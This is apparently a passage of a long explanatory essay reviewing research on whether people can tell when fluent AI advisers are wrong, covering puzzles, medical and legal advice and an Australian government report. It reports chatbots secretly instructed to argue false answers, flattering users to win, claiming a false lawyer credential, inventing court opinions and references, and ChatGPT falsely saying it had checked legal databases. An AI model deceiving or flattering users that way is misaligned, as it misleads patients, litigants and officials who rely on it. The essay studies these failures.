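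The count also gives every mistake the same weight. If a chatbot is right 90 per cent of the time, warmth in this example leads people to accept nine more correct answers and one more wrong answer in every hundred. That is worthwhile if the questions are about tigers, but if the wrong answer persuades somebody to replace chemotherapy with ginger, it could easily do more harm than the nine correct ones do good.

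## Can people tell when a fluent AI adviser is wrong?

How much harm a persuasive style does depends partly on whether people notice bad advice.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested this with seven puzzles like the ones Alter's group printed in an awkward font. In their first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a version of ChatGPT on the same screen. Hidden instructions made the chatbot argue confidently for the tempting wrong answer on some puzzles, chosen at random, and give the right answer on the others.

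People opened the chat on about half the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7 per cent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 per cent of the time. People without a chatbot solved 46 per cent of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71 per cent when it was set to give correct advice and 32 per cent when it was set to give wrong advice.

The 79.8 per cent figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves. The drop in puzzles solved, from 46 to 32 per cent, is a better measure, but it averages over all the puzzles, including those on which people never opened the chat. If the chatbot made no difference to those, the drop on the others was about 27 points. So for every 100 puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it on about 80 but solved only about 27 fewer than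 they would have without it. Overall, people with the chatbot did slightly better than people without one, since correct advice helped more than wrong advice hurt.

Shaw and Nave call the pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. The experiment recorded people's answers but not how they reached them, so it could not distinguish someone who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing from someone who copied the answer without thinking. Following the chatbot was not foolish either, since hidden instructions had made it unusually unreliable. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best policy.

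More worryingly, people with access to the chatbot rated their confidence in their answers 12 points higher on average than people without it (77 per cent compared with 65 per cent), although the share of puzzles they solved was only about 5 points higher. People were not significantly less confident when the chatbot had been wrong more often.

Paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback helped them tell correct advice from wrong advice. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for other participants. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they hadn't just become more suspicious. But they still followed most of the wrong advice they asked for, and because they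 received both money and feedback, we can't tell which made the difference.

### Fewer admissions of ignorance

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice makes people less willing to admit they can't answer a question, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. In the first three experiments, participants with access to AI chose whether to consult it. In the fourth, an answer from the model Step 3.5 Flash appeared automatically beside every question, much as an AI summary appears above search results.

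Saying "I don't know" can be useful. A patient who admits she doesn't know whether she needs surgery has a reason to get a second opinion, and she may lose that reason once a chatbot gives her an answer. Whether this leaves her worse off depends on how often the chatbot is right about such questions. An experiment that gives people wrong advice can't measure that.

### Learning from an adviser's record

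A patient who consults the same chatbot for months has more evidence of its reliability than someone who sees one answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn how reliable an AI adviser is, and whether they need feedback to do so. In four experiments, participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those again.

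In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, instructed to defend a particular answer whether or not it was true. During the first four conversations, it defended the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth and last, it always disagreed with the participant, so the researchers could see how much its record mattered. The table shows how many participants ended that conversation with the adviser's answer.

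| Participant's first answer and feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half of the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Sure and correct, with feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Sure and correct, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |

The first two rows come from separate experiments with 251 students in all. The last two come from a third experiment, in which the researchers assigned feedback at random.

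Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. In the third experiment, participants were about 95 per cent sure of a correct answer before their last conversation. An adviser that had been wrong in all four earlier conversations still talked 48 per cent of them out of it. An adviser that had always been right until then persuaded 38 per cent, but chance could easily explain the difference.

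With feedback, participants relied much more on the adviser with the good record. This did not help them in the third experiment, because the adviser's last answer was always wrong. When feedback had shown the adviser to be reliable, 67 per cent gave up a correct answer because of its advice, compared with 38 per cent without feedback. So feedback protected people from a bad adviser but made them more vulnerable to a good adviser's occasional error. This trade-off is usually worthwhile, since an adviser with a perfect record will seldom be wrong.

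Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high, and that seeing errors lowers it more than seeing successes raises it. In participants' first conversation with the AI adviser in the fourth experiment, it persuaded 83 per cent of those who disagreed with it, which left little room for trust to rise. The difference between 38 and 67 per cent suggests that trust can still rise when people start out sure of their own answer.

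### Noticing errors without learning from them

Participants without feedback noticed some errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the adviser changed their minds 81 per cent of the time when it argued for a true answer and 48 per cent when it argued for a false one. Yet those who had resisted its false claims were no more sceptical of it in the last conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

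Even people who reached that conclusion often followed the advice. In the first experiment, participants who had learned that the adviser was wrong four times in a row rated its reliability at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, but 61 per cent of them still took its answer to the last question. With only two possible answers, an adviser who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because the listener can choose the other answer, but most participants did not do so.

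They also thought the adviser was about as likely to have made honest mistakes as to have been told to mislead them, when in fact it had been told to mislead them. The difference would matter to a patient, because an adviser told to sell her an operation is likely to be wrong in the same direction every time.

### AI and human advisers

In the fourth experiment, the advisers were either GPT-5 or other participants recruited online. Everyone they advised received feedback. Across all five conversations, people ended up with the AI's answer 83 per cent of the time and the human adviser's 65 per cent of the time. A record of being right also helped the AI more. In the last conversation, the AI persuaded 90 per cent of people if it had always been right and 55 per cent if it had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51 and 45 per cent, a difference that could easily be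 due to chance.

Jones and colleagues describe this as greater trust in AI, but they had not told participants whether their adviser was a person or an AI. Nearly everybody who talked to the AI recognised it as one, while about half of those who talked to a person thought they were talking to an AI. The gap therefore probably came more from what the advisers wrote than from people's attitudes towards machines. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', and it used mathematical arguments in 59 per cent of conversations, compared with 13 per cent for the humans.

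The human advisers were also not experts. They had found the same questions difficult, and in nearly half of the conversations they had to argue against their own earlier answer. Because the experiment compares a well-informed machine with a stranger who may be guessing, it is weak evidence about whether a patient would believe a chatbot over her doctor.

### When the truth had an advantage

If true answers are easier to defend, a conversation should help people find them even when they know little about the adviser. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the adviser's record could not distort a comparison between true and false answers. When the AI disagreed with participants, it persuaded 81 per cent of them if its answer was true and 71 per cent if it was false.

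Nearly all of this advantage came from people who were confident in their own answers. The researchers estimate that truth's advantage was about 1 percentage point when participants had been 50 per cent sure of their answer and about 17 points when they had been 90 per cent sure. People who were confident and right were hard to persuade, perhaps because they knew enough to see what was wrong with the AI's argument. But people mostly ask for advice when they aren't sure. Confidence was also an unreliable guide on these questions, since 45 per cent of the answers given with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong.

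The advantage also depended on having a conversation. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a message claiming that a particular answer was correct, with no reasons. These messages changed fewer minds, but false ones changed about as many as true ones. Arguments seem to persuade people but also let them find faults in the reasoning.

### Who resisted

People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, were somewhat harder to persuade. Similarly, in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants with more of this trait solved more puzzles when the chatbot was wrong, as did those who scored higher on a short intelligence test. Those who trusted AI more solved fewer.

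Knowing the subject did not seem to make students harder to mislead in Jones and colleagues' experiments. Students who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly at first, but the AI persuaded them as often as less expert students. However, only 3 per cent of the self-ratings were "advanced", so this result shows little about specialists. A surgeon might easily spot an error about spinal discs that would fool a student after one anatomy course.

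None of these experiments tested whether the advisers' style made them persuasive, unlike the experiments on warmth. The closest comparison is in the third experiment, where the adviser persuaded 42 per cent of people in the final round through conversations and 17 per cent through bare messages. A conversation adds reasons, length and friendliness at once, so any of these could explain the gap.

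Jones and colleagues looked for persuasive tactics in the transcripts. The AI's odds of winning were about 2.5 times as high when it flattered the participant in its first message, after adjusting for what the participant had written. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so the AI may have flattered people who already seemed likely to agree. Persuasion doesn't seem to require much flattery, since GPT-5 flattered people far less often than GPT-4.5 and was still highly persuasive.

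### Why the usual checks work less well

In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher P. D. Magnus (2025) suggests why people might struggle to judge such an adviser. He argues that five methods we commonly use to decide whether to believe a source all work badly for chatbots.

One way to judge advice is to rely on sources with established authority. Magnus argues that a chatbot cannot have such authority because it models how people write, not the world they write about, and so produces sentences without regard to whether they are true. He considers the objection that a language model trained only on records of the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board. He replies that a chatbot has also learned from discussions of the game's history and of Shakespeare's play, and any of that text can influence the move it suggests.

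This reply shows that chatbots can go wrong, but so can human authorities. A thermometer has no concern for truth either, and people reasonably trust it because it is usually right. By Goldman's reasoning about track records, people could also reasonably trust a chatbot on questions it reliably answers correctly. Magnus's better argument against relying on a track record is that a chatbot's accuracy varies with the topic and the wording of the question, and can change whenever its developer adjusts it.

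The second method is to ask whether the author writes like someone who knows the subject. Magnus thinks this works fairly well for people, because they usually pick up some physics while learning to write like physicists. Like Maynard, he argues that this connection doesn't hold for chatbots.

People also judge whether a claim is plausible in itself. Magnus accepts that this can expose some of a chatbot's errors. When he asked ChatGPT about the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis", it said the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, which anybody can see is wrong from the name alone. Jones and colleagues' results fit this, since people who were confident and right often rejected false answers. But Magnus also thinks a plausible answer deserves no trust, because a chatbot doesn't distinguish between asserting something and guessing. That is too strong, since matching a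 chatbot's wording to its internal confidence can help users judge its answers, as Blanchard and colleagues describe.

A fourth method is to test a source on something familiar before trusting it on something new. This works with most sources because their knowledge is unlikely to run out exactly where the reader's does. But Magnus found that ChatGPT could describe a well-known argument about risk in science quite well and then give a false account of a closely related thesis. When he asked about the thesis alone, the chatbot said it had no information, so asking about the argument first made things worse. His example comes from a 2023 version of ChatGPT, so it doesn't show how uneven current systems are. Jones and colleagues also produced this kind of failure deliberately, by having an adviser give four correct answers and then argue for a false one.

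The last method is to compare several sources. Asking several chatbots adds little if they make the same mistakes, as the AI judges in Gehrmann's experiment may have done. Magnus asks why anyone who plans to consult more traditional sources should use a chatbot at all. One answer is that checking can be much quicker than searching. A patient might need days to find the most relevant trial of back surgery, but if a chatbot names one, she can look it up in a minute. Many chatbots can now search the web and link to what they find, so she can read the source herself.

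Magnus accepts that his survey doesn't prove chatbots can never be trusted, since there may be other methods of judging them and people can combine the ones he lists. His argument shows that users can't simply judge a chatbot by the habits that work for human advisers. Whether they can tell in practice when it is wrong depends on how often they look for better evidence.

### What people do in real conversations

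*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined what users do in ordinary conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, rather than in an experiment, where people know that somebody is studying their answers. Biswas and Lin collected 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, from conversations that users had made public or agreed to share up to October 2025. A language model then classified the users' messages.

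In about three quarters of the pairs, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7 per cent of these pairs, and carried on without visible doubt in the rest. Scrutiny was concentrated in some conversations and rare in others.

About 32 per cent of the answers contained phrases that appealed to research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.3 per cent contained a written-out web address. The saved conversations may be missing some links that users saw, so the real gap could be smaller. A phrase such as "research shows" can make an answer sound well founded without giving the reader anything to look up.

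It is hard to say whether 28.7 per cent is too low, because Biswas and Lin did not assess whether the chatbots' answers were right. Users may have been accepting good answers. The records also don't show whether users looked elsewhere, as many participants in Yazan and colleagues' study did.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, gave 77 participants a quiz, an article to summarise and a trip to plan, with help from a chatbot based on GPT-4. They planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers and counted how many ended up in participants' work. To see how people worked with the chatbot, they also used a browser extension to record every click, scroll and keypress.

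Participants who let few errors through tended to read the task carefully first and to edit what they pasted. Those who let many through often skipped the instructions, copied whole passages and kept going back to the chatbot's answers. These are correlations, and the time limits encouraged some of the copying, because the researchers had set them so that participants would need the chatbot's help.

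Some of the participants who relied too much on the chatbot doubted an answer, asked the chatbot follow-up questions, and then accepted the false information anyway. Biswas and Lin would count such a question as checking, although it only sends the user back to the system that made the mistake. Magnus describes a lawyer who did this in 2023 when he asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had given him were real. ChatGPT replied that it had confirmed they were in legal databases, which it had no way of consulting.

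## What happens when fluent AI systems advise on health, law and public decisions?

The lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether his cases were real could have looked them up in a legal database. A patient who asks a chatbot whether her back needs surgery can't look up the answer, and she may never find out whether it was right. Judging an adviser by manner is riskier when the advice can't be checked, and riskier still when the adviser loses nothing by being wrong. A patient can sue Dr Allen, and a medical board can take away the doctor's licence, but neither can punish a chatbot.

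The company that runs the chatbot may have to pay, though. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case mentioned in *New sources of inaccuracy*, the airline's chatbot told a bereaved customer that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. The airline refused to pay and denied responsibility for the answer. A Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars. He had a screenshot of the answer and could compare it with the airline's written policy. But a patient who got bad advice about her back would first have to discover that it was bad, and then prove that it had harmed her.

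OpenAI says that more than 230 million people use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice each week, according to *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026).

### How laypeople rate medical answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, an early language model, answer 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public. Four physicians judged the AI's answers, and the researchers classed 56 per cent as high in accuracy and 44 per cent as low. They then showed 96 laypeople ten answers each without saying who had written them. These came from a pool of 30 answers by doctors, 30 high-accuracy answers by the AI and 30 low-accuracy answers by the AI.

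| | Doctors | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Understood the answer (1–5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

Participants judged 87 per cent of the AI's "low accuracy" answers valid, almost the same share as for its accurate answers. However, a "low accuracy" answer was not necessarily wrong, because the group included answers that one physician called accurate and the other three rated "maybe".

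People trusted the AI about as much as they trusted doctors. This is less alarming than it sounds, because physicians who rated both kinds of answer without knowing the source found no significant difference in accuracy. The worrying result is that laypeople hardly distinguished the AI's better answers from its worse ones.

Polish may explain part of their preference for the AI. Answers from the two sources were about the same length and scored about the same on a standard readability formula, but such formulas use word and syllable counts and don't measure careless writing. One doctor's answer about taping fingers contained "iif" and "circulaiton". The participants were also only imagining being patients, and GPT-3 is several generations old.

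### When a capable model doesn't help its users

A model that answers well by itself may still be of little use to a patient. In *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues reported an experiment in which 1,298 people in the United Kingdom read descriptions of medical problems, then said what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home.

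Given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 95 per cent of cases and chose the right kind of care in 56 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in about a third of cases at best, and chose the right care in at most 44 per cent. They did no better than people using their own sources.

Some users left out important symptoms. The models often mentioned a relevant condition alongside irrelevant ones, and users failed to pick it out. In one case, two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

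Bean's group showed that a model's exam scores can greatly overstate how much it helps a user. The study did not vary how fluent the answers were, so it doesn't show that fluency misled anyone. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at prompting users for missing symptoms.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from a good model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 American doctors access to GPT-4. The doctors with access had a median score of 76 per cent on written cases, compared with 74 per cent for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without access. The doctors who had the model apparently used it too little, much as participants in the dot experiments gave too little weight to their most accurate adviser.

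### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Training may help doctors use a model's knowledge. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a randomised trial of 60 doctors who had taken a course on AI. Those with access to GPT-4o scored about 71 per cent on written cases, compared with about 43 per cent for those with only conventional sources.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested whether trained doctors notice when the model is wrong. The study ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025 with 44 doctors, all of whom had completed 20 hours of AI training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers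 had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored an average of 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for those whose recommendations included errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the drop on those cases was about twice as large. Professionals who have learned to expect errors therefore also show the over-reliance that Shaw and Nave found with puzzles.

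The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors with half-flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. It was also small, with results for 44 participants, six fewer than its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists. For a hospital deciding whether to buy such a system, the balance between the benefit in the first trial and the loss in the second depends on how often the system is wrong in ordinary use.

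### How often are chatbots wrong about health?

In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) lists the versions as ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Grok 2 and Meta AI with Llama 3.3.

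The researchers called an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson who followed it without professional guidance to ineffective treatment or harm. Of the 250 answers, 30 per cent were somewhat problematic and 20 per cent highly problematic. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the chatbots were consistently confident and added few caveats. They refused to answer only twice. If good and bad answers sound equally certain, the tone has a likelihood ratio of about 1, which means it gives almost no evidence of whether an answer is good.

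These answers were fluent but not easy to read, because all five chatbots wrote at a level suited to a university graduate. Readers who accepted them may have been responding more to professional vocabulary than to ease of reading. The audit can't show whether they were, because it measured the answers and not readers' reactions.

Tiller and colleagues chose questions that would push the chatbots towards misinformation, and they accept that this may have inflated the share of problematic responses. The audit therefore does not show that chatbots get half of all health questions wrong. Questions that called for a list or a free answer produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic responses. LBC's *AI chatbots often ‘hallucinate’ and give inaccurate medical information, study says* quotes one question with a false premise: "Which alternative therapies are better than chemotherapy to treat cancer?"

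In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, graders marked 5.4 per cent of chatbots' answers to questions about weight-loss surgery as incorrect, compared with 17.3 per cent of human experts' answers. They considered about 2.7 per cent of the chatbots' answers potentially harmful or misleading, compared with 9.8 per cent of the experts'. ChatGPT-3.5 gave no incorrect answers, whereas LBC reports that 52 per cent of ChatGPT's answers in Tiller's audit were problematic. Error rates evidently depend on the questions and the marking scheme as much as on the system.

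Newer systems still make mistakes. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* examined 44 answers about a wrist cartilage injury. Eight contained something inaccurate or misleading, four from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash, but none met the study's standard for potential harm. ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity made no errors, but each gave only 11 answers, and a system that is wrong about a fifth of the time could still answer 11 questions without a mistake.

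The two systems that made no errors also tended to write more readable answers. This is weak evidence that readability could help a patient choose between chatbots, even if it doesn't help her spot a particular chatbot's mistakes. With only four systems, the pattern may well be a coincidence.

References are a less reliable sign. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found that 18 to 50 per cent of ChatGPT-5.2's references on this skin condition were made up, as were 10 to 58 per cent of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70 per cent of the questions, so its answers would have looked less scholarly. *New sources of inaccuracy* cites a much lower rate of made-up references, 0.6 per cent, for ChatGPT on scientific topics with a broad, established consensus. A patient who has found real references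 on a well-studied topic should therefore not assume that references on an obscure one exist.

### What an answer leaves out

An omission is harder for a reader to notice than a false statement. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* describes a chatbot answer that left out emergency precautions about miscarriage. The rosacea study cites an evaluation of four older chatbots in which 5 to 13 per cent of answers were unsafe, depending on the chatbot.

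In *Between Knowledge and Care*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) studied what patients and doctors notice in advice about type 2 diabetes. They collected 784 questions that 21 patients in China remembered asking AI systems. They put 66 representative questions to GPT-4-turbo, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and ERNIE Bot 4.5, and seven doctors scored the answers out of 120.

The average score was 99 for factual questions and 88 for guidance on medication, where mistakes can do more harm. One answer explained the side effects of metformin, a common diabetes drug, but one of the doctors said it played down the need to stop the drug before certain scans. Another listed the pros and cons of a ketogenic diet without clearly warning patients with kidney disease against it. Someone who didn't already know about these risks could think both answers were complete.

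ERNIE Bot's answers scored highest of the four AI systems for practical instructions, although ChatGPT's were better overall. ERNIE Bot's steps were clear but sometimes lacked warnings for patients with eye or nerve damage. A patient might reasonably value clear steps, but in this comparison clarity was a poor guide to whether the advice was safe.

Chen and colleagues use the term "fluency illusion" for polished language that gives an impression of authority the medical content doesn't support. The patients rated AI highly for convenience (9.1 out of 10) and general satisfaction (8.1). But they were rating their own past experience and never saw the answers the doctors scored, so the study can't show that polish misled them. They also said they valued AI for routine questions and preparing for appointments, and one patient said they would always follow the doctor if the two disagreed. *New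 sources of inaccuracy* likewise describes the persuasive effect of fluent errors as something researchers still need to test.

### A clinic where AI advice reduced errors

The best field evidence on the other side comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. In 2025 Penda and OpenAI reported results from 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. They had randomly assigned some clinicians to use AI Consult, a tool based on GPT-4o that read the notes as the clinician entered them. It showed green if it found no problem, yellow for possible concerns and red for serious ones, which the clinician had to look at before continuing.

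Independent doctors then reviewed the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. The reviewers found no case where the tool's advice had caused harm.

The tool helped more once managers encouraged clinicians to use it. At the start, 35 to 40 per cent of visits ended with a red warning unresolved. That share fell to about 20 per cent among clinicians who could see the warnings and stayed near 40 per cent among those who couldn't.

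Two features of AI Consult may explain why it did better than the chatbots in Bean's experiment. It had the clinician's full notes, so nobody had to guess which symptoms to mention. Its signal also varied with what it found in the notes, whereas a chatbot that sounds equally sure of everything gives the user no reason to check one answer more carefully than another. The study did not test these features separately.

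The study also doesn't prove that patients got healthier. At follow-up, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. The reviewers worked from written records, so some of the improvement may reflect better note-taking. OpenAI had a commercial interest in a good result. Still, the study followed real patients for weeks, which few of the experiments on over-reliance have done.

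### Legal advice

Laypeople seem to like AI's legal advice as much as its medical advice. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) wrote 18 questions based on posts in an online forum about British law. GPT-4o and three UK lawyers answered them. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each answer.

Fifty people who didn't know the sources rated the AI's answers 7.23 on average and the lawyers' 6.74. A second experiment with 78 people found a smaller difference in the same direction (7.08 against 6.82). Among another 50 people who knew who wrote each answer, the difference almost disappeared (7.42 against 7.30). In a third experiment, 110 people could tell the two sources apart better than chance, so the preference for AI didn't depend on the texts being indistinguishable.

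The experiments measured willingness to act, not legal accuracy, so these ratings don't show whether people preferred worse advice. One example suggests how they might. A homeowner asked about a council that had rejected a coloured metal fence and insisted on plain timber. The AI cited two Acts of Parliament and advised complying. The lawyer explained that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, except in places such as conservation areas. A homeowner who followed the AI's advice might give up a legal fence without ever learning that it was legal.

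Part of the AI's advantage may also have come from a false credential. Three of its answers began with words such as "As a lawyer" or "As your legal advisor", and the researchers removed these only for the third experiment.

Lawyers have better ways to check, but some don't use them. Magnus describes the case of *Mata v. Avianca*. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight in 2019. Avianca asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the claim, arguing that he had sued too late. One of Mata's lawyers used ChatGPT to look for precedents, and in March 2023 the lawyer's firm filed a reply citing several cases that did not exist.

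Avianca's lawyers couldn't find the cases and told the judge, who ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. They submitted opinions that ChatGPT had made up. Like the answers from the model that Sahoo and Shenk trained to use legal jargon, the opinions looked plausible, and they included judges' names and docket numbers. But the judge, who knew how real opinions read, called the legal analysis in one of them "gibberish". In June 2023 he fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to the judges whose names appeared on the false opinions. He also dismissed Mata's claim because it had been filed too late.

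The number of known court cases involving made-up AI content keeps rising, even though a courtroom should be one of the easiest places to catch it. The other side has a strong reason to look, and a search takes minutes. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list of court decisions maintained by the researcher Damien Charlotin, included 1,455 in a version from May 2026. By 10 October the total was 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill.

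This 50 per cent rise in five months may have happened because more lawyers are using AI systems and courts are looking harder for false citations. It doesn't necessarily mean that the systems are getting less accurate. The list isn't enough to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without a problem, and it leaves out errors that no court noticed.

Tools made for lawyers search real legal documents before answering, but this doesn't prevent every error. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucinations in 17 to 33 per cent of such tools' answers. The article counted both false citations and misdescriptions of real sources as hallucinations. A lawyer who only confirms that a cited case exists would miss the misdescriptions, and the real citation might make the answer more convincing.

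### A report for the Australian government

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte, which had cost about 440,000 Australian dollars. The report reviewed the computer system the department uses to penalise jobseekers who don't meet the conditions for welfare payments. It had the usual signs of careful work, including a long list of academic references and a quotation from a federal court judgment.

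Deloitte's report contained a false quotation and some references that did not exist. Christopher Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the problem when he saw that it credited his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field, the Associated Press reported in October 2025. He found up to 20 errors. Deloitte then issued a corrected version, disclosing that it had used a version of GPT-4o, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

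The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. That may be true, since a recommendation can be sound even if its footnote is false. But Rudge pointed out that the new version sometimes replaced one false reference with several real ones, which he took as a sign that the original claims had not been based on any particular evidence. If so, the references were polish, and officials who treated them as a sign of research would have overestimated the report.

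The error came to light because one reader happened to know the supposed author. Officials often commission reports because they lack the expertise themselves, so they are poorly placed to notice such errors. Jobseekers who might lose their payments had the most at stake and even less chance of checking the report. Deloitte lost part of its fee and some of its reputation, neither of which a chatbot has to lose. That risk gives consulting firms a reason to check references, but not necessarily claims that outsiders can't easily test.

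### A system that is right 95 per cent of the time

Someone could object that this matters little if the system is usually right. A patient who follows a chatbot that is right more often than her doctor is being sensible, even if she can't tell which answers are wrong.

Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions, gets 950 right and writes all 1,000 equally well. A user who trusts every answer will be right 95 per cent of the time, which may be better than she could do any other way. Her trust is sound on average, but she can't use fluency to find the 50 wrong answers, because the right ones are just as fluent. If she asks 20 questions and errors are independent, she has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

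Whether this matters depends on what a mistake costs compared with what it costs to check. Suppose a check always reveals the truth and costs C, while acting on a wrong answer costs L. Trusting an answer without checking costs 0.05 × L on average, so checking is worthwhile when

0.05 × L > C, or L > 20 × C.

Suppose an AI system is wrong 5% of the time, whether a user asks for a film to watch or the dose of a drug. If checking an answer costs £10 in time and trouble, it is worthwhile only when a mistake would cost more than £200. The user can reasonably accept the film recommendation unchecked. But if a mistake about the dose would cost her £10,000 in lost earnings and treatment, trusting the answer would cost her £500 on average, so checking is worthwhile every time.

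With a better cue, she could check less. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the system hedges 80 per cent of its wrong answers and 10 per cent of its right ones.

| | Hedged | Not hedged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Share that are wrong | 30% | 1.2% | 5% |
| A £10 check pays if a mistake costs more than | £34 | £865 | £200 |

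If a mistake would cost £500, she should now check only the 135 hedged answers. That costs £1,350 instead of £10,000 and finds 40 of the 50 errors. Checking 135 answers at random would find about seven. If a developer trained the system to stop hedging because users dislike hedges, its accuracy would stay at 95 per cent, but she would lose this saving.

An average of 95 per cent can also hide where the errors are. Suppose 950 of 1,000 questions are routine and the system gets 98 per cent of them right, while the other 50 are urgent and it gets only 38 per cent right. It still answers 950 questions correctly overall. A patient with an urgent question who relies on the average will think she has a 5 per cent chance of a wrong answer when it is really 62 per cent. The gap between facts and medication in Chen and colleagues' study was far smaller, but in the same direction.

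The cost of checking also varies between people. Chen and colleagues suggest that patients compare AI with having no information, while doctors compare it with good medical care. For a patient who lives near a clinic, a second opinion about surgery costs little compared with an unnecessary operation. If seeing a doctor costs another patient £500 in lost wages and a day's travel, then by the same formula she should check only when a mistake would cost more than £10,000. She may be right to accept answers that a patient in a city should check, but she will then also bear more of the system's mistakes.

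## What makes people judge advice by its quality instead of its presentation?

A patient who would lose £500 by seeing a second doctor needs cheaper ways to judge the advice she already has. Employers have a similar problem with applicants whose work they have never seen, and psychologists have spent decades measuring which hiring methods help employers choose better workers.

### Structured interviews and work samples

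In an unstructured interview, the employer chats with each applicant and forms an impression. In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same job-related questions, and the interviewers score each answer against criteria they wrote beforehand. An applicant can still be charming, but the interviewers score what she says, for example about the last time she dealt with an angry customer. In a work sample, applicants do part of the job.

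*Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) concluded that hiring methods are useful but predict performance much less well than psychologists had thought. The correlations below come from the same group's follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023). The last column assumes bell curves.

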